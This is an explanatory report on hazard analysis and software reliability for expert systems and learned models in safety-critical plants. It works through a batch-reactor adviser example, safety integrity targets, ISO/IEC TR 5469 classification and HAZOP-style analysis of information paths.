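# Hazard analysis and software reliability of knowledge-based systems in safety-critical industry

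## What knowledge-based systems are and where industry has used them

A knowledge-based system, or expert system, is a program that draws conclusions by applying stored expert knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. From the 1980s, chemical companies, nuclear utilities and safety regulators built such programs to diagnose faults, sort alarms, advise operators during upsets and help engineers design protective equipment. Most were advisory systems, which left a person to decide whether to act on their output. A few were closed-loop systems, which acted on the plant without waiting for a person's decision.

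Engineers analyse the hazards of such a program to learn how a wrong conclusion could contribute to an accident, and study its reliability to learn how often wrong conclusions will occur. Both are harder to determine than for most software, because a knowledge-based system can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give bad advice if the expert was mistaken or never considered the case at hand. The same is true of learned models, which industry now uses for many of the same jobs and whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote.

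### Rules, facts and the inference engine

A knowledge-based system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules, facts and data, and an inference engine, a separate program that selects and applies the rules. In an ordinary control program, the programmer fixes the order of the tests and actions, and knowledge about the plant is scattered through the code. In a knowledge-based system, an engineer can add a rule without changing the engine. However, the order in which the rules apply depends on the case, so nobody has written down or read the full sequence of steps the program will follow.

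Imagine a batch reactor. Operators feed a chemical into a vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat, and water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If the feed continues while the jacket removes too little heat, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up and the vessel heats faster still. Engineers call this a thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel. An independent high-temperature trip, with its own sensor and its own valve, shuts off the feed at 95 °C. Beside it runs an adviser, which reads the ordinary temperature sensor and the coolant flow meter and displays a recommendation to the operator. Its knowledge base has four rules:

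- R1: if the temperature is high and the coolant flow is low, stop the feed.
- R2: if the temperature is high and the coolant flow is normal, suspect the temperature sensor.
- R3: if the temperature sensor is suspect, continue the feed.
- R4: if the temperature is rising fast, stop the feed.

Suppose "high" means above 80 °C and "rising fast" means more than 2 °C a minute. The sensor reads 86 °C, the coolant flow is normal and the reading is rising by 0.5 °C a minute. The engine starts from these facts and looks for rules whose conditions they meet. R1 fails because the flow is not low, and R4 fails because the rise is too slow. R2 fits, so the engine adds to its store the fact that the temperature sensor is suspect. On the next pass, that fact satisfies R3, and the display reads "continue the feed". No further rule applies, so the engine stops.

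Engineers call this reasoning from facts to conclusions forward chaining, and it suits a program that monitors a stream of plant data. Backward chaining suits a program that somebody consults with a question. The engine starts with a possible conclusion, say "continue the feed", and finds a rule that would yield it, R3. R3 requires a suspect sensor, which R2 would establish from a high temperature and a normal flow. The engine looks up those two readings, or prompts the operator for them, only at this point.

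The advice is right if the sensor has drifted. But if scale on the jacket wall is keeping the heat in while the water flows normally, the reading is true and the operator is feeding a reactor that is overheating. If the temperature had been rising by 3 °C a minute, R4 would have fired as well, and the same four rules would have produced both "continue the feed" and "stop the feed". What the operator then sees depends on how the engine ranks competing rules, and the chemist who supplied the rules may not know about that ranking.

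Real rule sets had the same structure but were larger. The fullest early survey is IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the record of a meeting that the International Atomic Energy Agency held in Vienna in October 1988. It includes DIAREX, a system that diagnosed failures in Japanese boiling-water reactors. DIAREX's rules linked a broken feedwater heater to colder feedwater, colder feedwater to a change in neutron flux, and that change to an emergency shutdown of the reactor. One rule contained a 30-second delay, and any rule like R4 needs some similar way to represent time. The developers tested DIAREX against a full-scale simulator of an 1,100-megawatt plant, including cases with several failures at once. The survey also describes backward reasoning as a method for severe accidents, in which a program works back from the safe state to the pumps and valves still available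 to find how operators could reach that state.

A learned model has no explicit rule like R3. Engineers train it by giving it inputs paired with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until the error is small. The IAEA's later volume *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) listed learning by example among the features that set neural networks, the main learned models of the time, apart from earlier artificial intelligence. For the reactor, engineers might train a network on the temperature records of a thousand past batches to estimate the chance of a runaway. The network could well do better than the four rules. But a reviewer who dislikes R3 can point to it, delete it and see what changes, which nobody can do with a few thousand weights. A language model, a learned model that produces text and in some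 products calls software tools, raises the same difficulty with far more weights.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

A hazard is a state of the plant that can lead to injury, death or major damage. Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* uses a somewhat wider definition that includes danger to society and the environment. In the example, the hazard is a hot vessel full of unreacted chemical with too little cooling. The words "continue the feed" on a screen are one possible cause of that hazard, but are not a hazard in this sense.

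Risk combines how often an event happens with how bad it is, and the IAEA working groups of 1988 calculated it as frequency × consequence. A safety function is an action needed to reach or keep a safe state, here shutting off the feed to an overheating reactor. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed at most about once a year, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails dangerously when it is needed.

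| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that work continuously the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead.

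If the reactor overheats badly enough to need its trip once in ten years, and the trip fails on one demand in 200 (SIL 2), runaways occur 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. This assumes that whatever caused the overheating did not also disable the trip. The adviser can change how often the trip is needed. Good advice that leads operators to stop the feed early reduces demands on the trip. If R3 leads them to carry on in cases they would otherwise have caught, and demands double to one in five years, runaways also double, even though the trip itself is unchanged.

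### What industry built first

The IAEA working group on applications counted about 40 expert systems for nuclear plants in 1988, and thought it had missed others, particularly in the United States and Japan. Their sizes varied widely. A Canadian on-line diagnosis program had 50 rules and took two man-months to build, while an operator adviser for the Paks nuclear station in Hungary was listed with 10,000 rules and 24 man-years. Most countries were still building prototypes, and the systems in place were mainly rule-based programs on personal computers.

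Fault diagnosis was the most common task. An advisory system from the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, was used when a running plant suddenly became unstable. The operator answered true-or-false questions, and the system applied its 70 rules to reach an intermediate conclusion and sometimes a suggestion about what to do next. The working group on risk studies added that the system was "not smarter than the operator" but could support the operator's self-confidence. More confidence would not necessarily help an operator who was wrong.

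Alarm analysis came close behind. When an electrical breaker opens and a pump stops, the low-pressure alarm at the pump's outlet adds no information, so a program can suppress it. Harder versions of the task involve ranking the remaining alarms by urgency, or inferring from the whole pattern which event set them off. Chemical companies also had trouble with alarms. In Process Engineering's *Send for an EXPERT* (2000), Chris Hotblack of BP Chemicals warned that floods of alarms could overload an operator's ability to reason. BP, Honeywell, Texaco and the software firm Gensym were then developing AEGIS, an expert system meant to catch problems before they set off alarms. The consortium had $20 million and aimed to cut preventable upsets by 90 per cent.

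British Nuclear Fuels took a different approach to diagnosing faults in the machines that assembled fuel bundles at Springfields, near Preston. Its engineers could not write rules because they had to design the diagnostic program before they knew what the plant would look like or what would go wrong with it. Instead, the program compared plant data with a store of past faults and gave the operator the closest matches, ranked by probability. When nothing matched, the operator entered the cause and remedy for future use. Process Engineering described it as a system that matures with experience, which implies that it was least useful when the plant was new.

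Engineers used other programs at their desks. The French utility EDF used a tool called EXPRESS to help generate fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to one unwanted event, for three safety-related systems at the Paluel nuclear station. Regulators also built advisory programs. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) built a series of them, partly to capture what its senior staff knew before they retired, and gave them away. According to Route Fifty's *OSHA digitizes its expertise* (2000), private consultants charged $500 to $4,000 for a written report on a company's potential hazards, and even large firms with their own safety staff used the free programs. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had DUST-EXPERT, a program that gave advice on protecting plant against dust explosions.

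Knowledge-based systems were rarely used for closed-loop control. The IAEA survey shows a small group of rule-based process controllers and treats all other systems as sources of advice for a human user. Its participants ruled out giving an expert system any role above that of a person. They also scored a dozen possible applications out of 24 for benefit and for achievability. A simulator for training maintenance staff scored 10 for benefit and 20 for achievability, while diagnosis after an emergency shutdown scored 17 and 8. The participants stressed that the scores were subjective, but it is believable that nobody yet knew how to provide dependable advice for the jobs where it would reduce risk most.

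HSE's research report RR508, *Evaluation into the success of occupational health and safety regulators and organisations*, found little information on how organisations used expert systems and "no robust evaluation evidence". It drew on a search of the international literature, consultation with 46 organisations and case studies of six expert systems. The report covered work at height, workplace transport, slips and trips, and noise and vibration, so it cannot settle whether such systems made reactors or chemical plants safer. Still, the fields it covered have many users and frequent injuries, so a measurable effect on safety should have been easier to find there than in a nuclear control room. The report nonetheless recommended how HSE could continue towards an expert system of its own.

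### The turn to neural networks

By the 1996 IAEA meeting in Manchester, some drawbacks of rules were familiar. Large rule sets were hard to maintain and slow in real time. One kind of system let plant staff enter their own cause-and-effect rules, which was supposed to end the dependence on specialists, but the rule language and checking procedures were so elaborate that plant engineers had to retrain as specialists in writing rules. Neural networks offered an alternative because they needed examples instead of written rules. The participants found the results impressive but judged both expert systems and neural networks too immature for emergencies.

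Industry went ahead with trials of neural networks. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarised a two-year programme in which the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 UK-based companies investigated using them to monitor and control processes. In the same year HSE published Paulo Lisboa's report *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly, computer scientists at the University of York, cite it as an extensive review of the field and add that the networks had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. Developers had plenty of good test results but no way to analyse what a network had learned, so they could not show that they had found the dangerous outputs and dealt with them.

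### What industry runs now

The best recent evidence from Britain is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), for which the regulator's own staff collected 247 uses of artificial intelligence across 14 sectors. About 150 came from an anonymous survey, run mostly through LinkedIn from August to November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. The sample shows what kinds of use exist but is weak evidence of how common they are. Outsiders also cannot check the anonymous entries against named plants. The team sorted the entries with a language-processing model that was right on 84 per cent of a test sample, and a third of the entries were classed as "other", so the category percentages are rough.

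Control of plant and equipment made up 21 per cent. This category includes autonomous quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts, and learned models that optimise process plant, adjust fill-level limits as conditions change and monitor for overpressure. In the example reactor, such a model would change the 80 °C threshold from batch to batch. Closed-loop controllers, which were unusual in 1988, are now an ordinary application, at least among these respondents.

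Predictive maintenance, in which a model looks for signs of coming failure in sensor data and maintenance records, accounted for only 3.6 per cent of cases, or about nine. Vision systems that protect workers were more common. Their cameras check for helmets and other protective equipment, warn when pedestrians and vehicles come too close, and detect spills and leaks. Most of these systems alert a person, but one used on refuse lorries stops the bin lift from operating while a worker stands in the danger zone. Because that system carries out a safety function itself, probability of failure on demand applies to it directly.

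The most common use, accounting for a quarter of all entries, was writing health and safety documents (risk assessments, method statements and operating procedures), largely with language models. Some respondents also used generative tools to help with hazard and operability studies, in which a team works through a process looking for dangerous deviations, and with calculations of where flammable atmospheres may form. Others used language models to answer workers' safety questions live. One firm reported that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Managers reviewed the output and the firm did not use the model for high-risk operations, but its database entry has "N/A" under "assurance", the heading for evidence that the system is sound.

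Expert systems have almost disappeared from the list. Chambers and colleagues found them only in a niche of drone inspection, typically as programs that analyse flight logs. They may have missed some, because people who run an old rule-based adviser may no longer think of it as artificial intelligence. Nearly a quarter of the computer vision users did not know what kind of technology they had bought.

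Nuclear operators, who led the field in 1988, now look more hesitant, at least in Britain. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, drafted for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) between April 2025 and January 2026, concentrates on the features of AI that impede its adoption and rates the technology's overall maturity as relatively low. ONR has also tried a sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together. *Regulatory sandboxing* covers two applications of AI and lists Sellafield and Rolls-Royce Submarines among the organisations that contributed expertise. Its findings are based on discussion of those two applications, not on experience of using AI in a nuclear plant.

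## Deciding whether an adviser is safety-related and how reliable it must be

The example reactor's adviser is not connected to the feed valve, and the operator can ignore its advice. Some engineers would therefore say it needs no more safety analysis than a control-room handbook. Others would object that operators tend to do what they read on a screen. A company has to decide who is right before it knows how much to spend on building and testing the adviser.

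### Is an adviser more than a reference book?

*The Development of a Commercial “Shrink-Wrapped Application” to Safety Integrity Level 2*, by Clement, Cottam and colleagues, reports that the developers of DUST-EXPERT, HSE's program on dust explosions, met disagreement over whether an advisory system is safety-related. Some people thought calling it safety-related was like calling a book safety-related. Others had noticed that people take computed numbers "as gospel" and rarely double-check them, although they would double-check a point read off a graph.

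The comparison with a book has some merit. Fergus, Hoult and colleagues (1997) report in *DUST-EXPERT* that much of the program's text came from a guide by the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The methods for sizing explosion vents (openings that relieve the pressure of an explosion) came from published guidance. An error in that guidance would mislead a designer who used either the book or the program. The program is safer in one respect, because it will not run a calculation outside the range of vessel volumes and dust properties for which the method is valid, whereas a hurried reader can miss a note about the range.

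But a program also does some of the reader's work without showing it. Where the guidance consisted only of a graph, the developers fitted a curve to it, so the user gets a number and can't see how steep the line is or where it ends. The difference is larger at the reactor. A handbook would list possible reasons for a high temperature reading, including scale on the jacket wall, and leave the operator to work out which one applies. The adviser has already selected one, a faulty sensor. If that is wrong, the operator has to notice that the diagnosis needs to be redone.

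Clement and colleagues claim from experience that users take a program's advice as gospel, but they give no figures. Even if every user did so, not every program would be safety-related. A plant manager might accept a wrong forecast of next month's deliveries without question, and nobody would be hurt. But the claim does undermine the habit of counting users as a safeguard merely because they are free to disagree.

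HSE treated its own adviser as safety-related because it "must not give unsafe misleading advice". Its specialists and lawyers had earlier refused to release a version that contractors had written without formal quality assurance, though HSE specialists and the project's industrial sponsors kept using an edited copy. Fergus and colleagues attribute the refusal to concerns about liability, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the program was. Still, it makes sense to worry less about a program whose users could recognise a silly answer.

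IEC 61508 defines a safety-related system as a "designated system" that carries out required safety functions with the necessary integrity, which leaves open when an adviser should be designated. Clement and colleagues add that the standard did not exactly fit DUST-EXPERT, because the program had no equipment under its control. For a control room, HSE's *Control systems* gives a more useful test. If a safety function requires the operator to act, the operator is part of the safety-related system, and any supporting hardware or software, such as an alarm system, needs matching integrity. An adviser that operators rely on when deciding whether to stop the feed does the same job as an alarm.

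### Acting, advising and checking

An adviser's role in practice depends on whether it acts or only advises, whether the user can check its answer in the time available, and what else would prevent an accident.

IAEA participants called advisory use "open loop", as opposed to closed-loop control. In a closed loop, every dangerous output reaches the machine, so the program's failure rate contributes directly to the failure rate of the function. In an open loop, the user may stop some of the wrong outputs. How many depends on the user's situation, which can change even when the software does not. If a company cuts its night shift from three operators to one, who then has time only to confirm each recommendation with a click, a reviewer should treat the system as closed-loop even though the drawings still show an open loop.

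Checking takes time, and the operator may have little of it. The reactor's sensor reads 86 °C and the trip acts at 95 °C. If the temperature rises at 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has 18 minutes before the trip is needed. At 3 °C a minute, the operator has three minutes, or less if the reaction is speeding up. The adviser uses some of this time. The IAEA working group split the response time of an on-line system into collecting the plant data, passing it to the expert system, preparing it, reasoning and displaying the result. It also warned that expert systems could respond very slowly to tasks that were within their scope but far from their average use. An unusual upset is such a task, so a reviewer needs the worst response time as well as the average.

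The operator also needs an independent reading to check the advice against. A display of the trip's own sensor would help. Rechecking the ordinary temperature sensor isn't an independent check, because the adviser used the same reading.

Some users have no second source against which to check the adviser. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a learned adviser for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. A leak develops over seconds and operators must decide within minutes, while a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The operator can compare the forecast with the present readings and look at the confidence bounds on the display, but cannot verify the forecast before the gas has spread. A designer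 sizing an explosion vent has weeks to check the answer, but a wrong one may go unnoticed until the plant has an explosion.

The remaining protection is whatever would prevent the accident if the operator followed wrong advice, which at the reactor is the trip. A reviewer can give credit for the trip only against errors it would catch. If bad advice led the operator to add the wrong chemical, and the mixture gave off toxic gas at 60 °C, a trip set at 95 °C would not prevent the release. A reviewer also can't give credit for the trip if the operator would switch it off after reading that a temperature sensor is suspect. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for the British nuclear industry, recommended that a safety case justify how the designers divide responsibilities between computers, people and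 conventional hardware.

### A target for the example reactor

The answers to those questions can go into a calculation. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the company will tolerate one accident from wrong advice in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. Operators ask for advice in 10 dangerous situations a year. They miss half of the wrong answers, and the trip fails 1 time in 100, which is somewhat worse than the 1 in 200 of the earlier example. Every wrong answer that the operator misses leads to a demand on the trip. Then:

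accidents a year = situations a year × chance of dangerously wrong advice × share of wrong answers missed × chance that the trip fails

Rearranging this gives the largest chance of dangerously wrong advice that the company can allow:

0.00001 ÷ (10 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0002

The adviser may give dangerously wrong advice once in 5,000 dangerous situations. With ten such situations a year, that is dangerously wrong advice once every 500 years and one demand on the trip every 1,000 years.

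A probability of 0.0002 lies in the SIL 3 band. This comparison only indicates the size of the probability, because the standard uses these bands for systems called on at most once a year, and operators would use this adviser more often. If the trip did not exist, or shared the adviser's sensor and failed along with it, the allowed probability would be 0.000002, or one in 500,000. The standard has no level for such a requirement, since the SIL 4 band goes no lower than 0.00001.

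The share of errors that operators catch is the least certain of the four inputs. The targets move with it as follows.

| Wrong answers caught | Allowed chance of wrong advice, with trip | Without trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 (border of SIL 3 and SIL 4) | 0.000001 (beyond SIL 4) |
| 50% | 0.0002 (SIL 3) | 0.000002 (beyond SIL 4) |
| 90% | 0.001 (border of SIL 2 and SIL 3) | 0.00001 (limit of SIL 4) |
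| 99% | 0.01 (border of SIL 1 and SIL 2) | 0.0001 (border of SIL 3 and SIL 4) |

An operator who catches half of the wrong answers relaxes the target by a factor of only two, compared with 100 for the trip. The operator would have to catch 99 of every 100 wrong answers to relax the target as much as the trip does.

A company with no evidence of its own should start from the top row, because published figures don't justify using the 90 per cent row. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on demand, and 0.01 as the best a company may achieve with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Those figures describe people whose equipment is prompting them to take the correct action, whereas the operator at the reactor sees a wrong recommendation on the screen. A later section covers the evidence on how often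 people notice such errors.

HSE's figures also show a larger problem with this reactor. Even if the adviser is always right, accidents will happen 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year if the operator fails to act correctly in 1 dangerous situation in 100. That is a hundred times the frequency that the company would tolerate from wrong advice. Improving the adviser won't fix this, but the company could look for ways to have fewer dangerous situations, or add a second independent protection that also fails 1 time in 100, such as a mechanical relief device. With both protections, failures to act would cause an accident once in 100,000 years, and the adviser's target would relax to 0.02, in the SIL 1 band. The two causes together would still produce accidents at twice the rate originally allowed, but engineers would know how to work on that problem.

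Spending the money on protection also fits what engineers can prove about software. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest" and that safety cases should not require more. They also found claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when those claims assume that two different programs fail independently. So if the trip were a second program, the company could not simply multiply by 0.01. For DUST-EXPERT, where a wrong vent size contributed relatively little to the overall risk, the developers worked to SIL 2.

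### Usage levels and technology classes

Most functional safety standards do not address artificial intelligence, and a few forbid it. The main attempt to fill this gap is the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its example classification scheme first sorts systems by usage level, meaning what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

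| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A learned model closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the trip |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool helps to write the trip's logic |
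| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps to design an alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A program forecasts stock levels from a copy of the plant data |

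The other half of the scheme classifies technology by how well engineers can assure it. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards fall short, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. Class III covers technology for which no such methods are known. India has adopted the whole text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

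At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for any class. At levels A to C, Class I technology can follow the existing standards, Class II needs requirements worked out for the application, and Class III has no accepted approach. Only level D allows a model to keep learning after the system goes into use.

Hand-written rules can qualify for Class I, because reviewers can assess the engineers' knowledge by ordinary methods. TR 5469 limits this to simple models, though, and warns that even decision trees soon become too complex to understand in real applications. Four rules are easy to review, but the Paks adviser had 10,000, which might well have been difficult. A neural network usually spans more than one class, since the software libraries beneath it can be Class I while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A buyer can therefore learn little about the model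 from a supplier's certificate for the libraries.

TR 5469 contains no rulings on the following four systems, so the entries apply its definitions to them.

| System | Usage level | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reactor adviser | C, or A2 if the risk is tolerable only when its advice is reliable | I, if engineers can review all the rules |
| Camera system that stops a bin lift | A1 | II or III |
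| Learned controller beside an independent trip | C, or A1 if it can change the trip setting | II or III |
| Language model that helps to design a trip | B1 | III |

On the invented figures, level A2 fits the reactor adviser better than level C. The adviser seems to fit level C because it changes the number of demands on the trip, but a note to that level describes techniques "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". If the adviser gave dangerously wrong advice 1 time in 100, there would be 0.0005 accidents a year, 50 times the tolerable frequency, so its failure would be critical. With enough independent protection around it, the same program would belong at level C.

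A similar solution works for the bin lift. If a camera is the only thing that stops the lift from hitting a worker, it has to meet the requirements for level A1, which it cannot do with a Class III model. If a conventional interlock provides all the protection that the risk calculation requires, the camera becomes an extra at level C. A Class III model does not meet the requirements for level C either, but the lorry no longer depends on it for safety. A learned controller that keeps retraining on live plant data has difficulty meeting even level C, because learning in service is barred.

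The language model belongs at B1 because the trip it helps to design will act automatically. Nobody can yet assure the model itself, so engineers have to provide the assurance by deriving the trip settings by another method and reviewing the result as they would any design. If the model sizes an explosion vent instead, it falls outside the wording of level B, which covers only electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but this doesn't make a wrongly sized vent any less dangerous.

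Developers may disagree about whether an adviser belongs at level C or level D. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen adviser at level D, because an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammable limit, whatever the forecast. They argue that faults in the parts monitoring the adviser may trigger unnecessary action but cannot compromise safety. But the adviser is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. A falsely reassuring forecast could lead them to wait, and the shutdown system, though intact, would then have to work more often. ISO/IEC's example for level C is a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". Level C is therefore the better fit, although the developers would lose the freedom to update the models in service, which they count among the advantages of level D.

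## Finding the hazards of a system that reasons

The calculation for the reactor adviser allowed dangerously wrong advice in one of every 5,000 dangerous situations, and treated wrong advice as a single event with one probability. Before engineers can estimate that probability, they have to work out what the wrong advice would be and what could cause it. The cause may be a faulty instrument, a bad rule, a confusing screen or a recent edit, and testing the program would expose only some of these.

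### What early reviewers worried about

In 1988 an IAEA working group listed five things that should not disrupt an expert system in a nuclear plant: measurement errors, failed sensors, changes to the knowledge base, wrong stored data (including conflicting rules) and bad operator actions. It suggested recording whether the system stayed fully functional after such a disturbance, or how much its speed or other performance changed. "Fully functional" has to include giving the right advice, because otherwise a system would pass even if a stuck flow meter made it promptly display the wrong instruction, such as "continue the feed".

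The reasoning itself can also go wrong. In *Computers in Chemical Plant*, written for HSE, Jones listed incorrect knowledge, incorrect inferences, misunderstanding by the user, breakdown of reasoning in unexpected situations and unacceptable value judgements. Value judgements are easy to overlook. R3, which continues the feed when the temperature sensor is suspect, puts saving a batch ahead of stopping a reactor whose temperature is in doubt, but the chemist who supplied the rule may never have thought of this as a value judgement. Jones wanted reviewers to find out who had interpreted the facts, on what basis the system drew its inferences, and how its builders had set values and priorities.

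Pearson (1992), in *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process Operations*, repeated a supplier's claim that more than 600 expert systems were controlling plant in real time worldwide. The IAEA survey had found only a handful of closed-loop controllers four years earlier, but it covered nuclear plants, and the supplier had a commercial interest in its claim. Pearson, an HSE inspector, was concerned about the specification and software of such systems, and about the limits of the operating conditions over which they had control. Experts also contradicted one another. For example, one chemist might have supplied R3 and another R4, which stops the feed when the temperature is rising fast, and each rule would have looked sensible alone.

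Regulators also worried that the adviser and the operator might interpret the same plant differently. Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst of Argentina's atomic energy commission warned in the IAEA volume that a new tool could bring "noise" into the control room in this way. They proposed eleven constraints on expert systems for nuclear accidents. The system had to recommend the same actions as the plant's procedures for abnormal events, and the regulator had to license any private knowledge in it. Conclusions drawn from uncertain models had to include a degree of confidence. The regulator also needed access to the stored plant data and evidence of how the advice changed when those data changed.

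Their description of shutdown procedures amounts to a criticism of R3. At the Embalse plant in Argentina, many different events could set off the same warnings, so operators responded to the symptoms by stopping the reactor and looked for the cause afterwards. R2 and R3 reverse that order by first inferring a cause, a faulty sensor, and then using it as a reason to keep going.

Designers of medical systems met the same difficulties. *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) describes intrinsic safety as only one of the challenges in building systems that recommend or take actions. *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Expert Systems* (Robertson and Fox, 2000) examined industrial systems for HSE. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one project on decision support for cancer treatment planned to use "safety axioms"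 against hazards nobody could foresee. An axiom for the reactor might be "never recommend feeding a vessel whose temperature is in doubt". It would block R3 even in cases that no hazard study had considered, though the plant would lose some good batches.

Accidents with ordinary computer control suggest that the people who maintain a system need as much attention as its logic. In the incident reports Jones analysed, poor safety integrity, such as missing back-up devices, caused more than 30 per cent of the incidents, poor maintenance more than 15 per cent, and poor control of modifications more than 10 per cent. These shares are rough because HSE only had the incidents that came to its inspectors' attention. But if at least a quarter of incidents began with maintenance or modification, a study of the running program alone would miss many of the causes.

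### Two paths to a wrong answer

The team analysing the adviser can start by drawing the path from the vessel to the operator's action and back:

vessel → sensor → fact → conclusion → display → operator → feed valve → vessel

Below it they draw the path by which knowledge enters the program:

chemist → written rule → edited knowledge base → inference engine

Nobody in the control room sees the second path, and a mistake there can have no effect for months until a particular case triggers it. A mistake can also do harm every day and still go unnoticed. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety-Related Applications* (2011) describes a laboratory that measured alcohol in blood serum and divided by 1.2 to get the value for whole blood. In 1984 its staff removed the division for a comparison with other laboratories. Afterwards somebody inserted a multiplication by 1.2 instead of restoring the division.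 Results would then have been 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the correct value, so a driver at 1.0 per thousand would have appeared to be at 1.44, above the 1.3 at which drivers lost their licences for a long period. The laboratory calculated about 1,500 wrong values before the error ended in March 1985.

A correct file can also end up in the wrong machine. In another of the encyclopaedia's cases, a technician borrowed the program cassette from a neighbouring robot and left a different one in its place. The colleague working on that robot loaded the cassette, expecting the usual movements, and collided with the machine. The same mix-up could happen at a reactor that makes several products if each product has its own set of rules.

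Some changes affect the advice even though the knowledge base stays the same. Pearson noted that technicians in a remote control room could re-range "smart" transmitters, the devices that send out a sensor's reading. Suppose a technician changes the range of the reactor's temperature transmitter from 0–150 °C to 0–200 °C and nobody updates the adviser, which keeps scaling the signal by the old range. A vessel at 95 °C then appears to be at 71 °C. Jones worried similarly about "teleservice", in which a supplier adjusted a customer's computer from elsewhere, possibly from a country where British safety law did not apply. The drawing needs to include all these people.

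The hazard analysis should also cover cables, power supplies and rooms, because they may connect equipment that looks separate. In 1982 the drilling rig Ocean Ranger lost control of its ballast after seawater came through a broken porthole and got into the control panel. The rig sank with all 84 of its crew. Pearson used the case to illustrate common cause failure, in which one event disables several things at once. If the adviser's sensor and the trip's sensor share a power supply, one blown fuse may leave the operator without advice or protection.

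### Guide words for each link

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for pipes and vessels. A team takes one part of the plant at a time, states what it should do, and combines that intention with guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *part of*, *as well as*, *other than*, *early* and *late*. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team looks for causes, such as a stopped pump, then for consequences and safeguards. The method also suits machines that work through a sequence of steps. *Safety critical systems for robot excavation* (Zhang, Bradley and Seward, 1993) uses it to identify hazards in relation to the steps of a robotic excavator's work. A batch reactor also needs to be analysed stage by stage, since a temperature that is harmless in one stage may be a warning in another.

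For the adviser, the team applies the words to information. The first link should give the adviser the vessel's present temperature. *No* might mean a frozen reading. If the reading freezes at 78 °C, no rule can fire, and the screen stays blank while the vessel heats up. An operator could easily take the blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong. *Less* might mean the re-ranged transmitter. *Late* might mean a delay on the plant network. If the temperature is rising by 3 °C a minute, a reading two minutes old is 6 °C too low.

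A fault in the coolant meter is worse. Suppose the coolant pump stops but the meter sticks at "normal". R1 should stop the feed, but it requires a low flow reading, so it does not fire. R2 and then R3 fire instead, and the advice changes from "stop the feed" to "continue the feed". Only R4 could still produce the right advice, and only if the temperature is rising faster than 2 °C a minute.

The IAEA volume describes a partial remedy for false readings in EXTRA, a system the French utility EDF developed for the Bugey nuclear station. EXTRA monitored the plant's electrical supplies by combining roughly 6,500 signals from the unit computer with stored knowledge of how the components were connected and how they worked. When the signals were inconsistent with that knowledge, an instrument had usually failed. The reactor adviser has only two readings, too few for such a check, although a one-way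 copy of the trip's own temperature reading would help.

At the link from fact to conclusion, *other than* leads to the case of scale on the jacket wall, where the adviser gives the wrong cause. *As well as* leads to R3 and R4 firing together. At the display, *part of* might mean that the adviser shows "continue the feed" but omits "because the temperature sensor is suspect", so the operator doesn't know which assumption to check.

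Applied between the operator and the plant, *other than* covers an operator doing the wrong thing with the right intention. Pearson reports that, after high pressure caused a trip, operators on a chemical plant overrode a shutdown function that they should have reset. The pressure rose too high again, and the plant, which handled highly toxic substances, released material.

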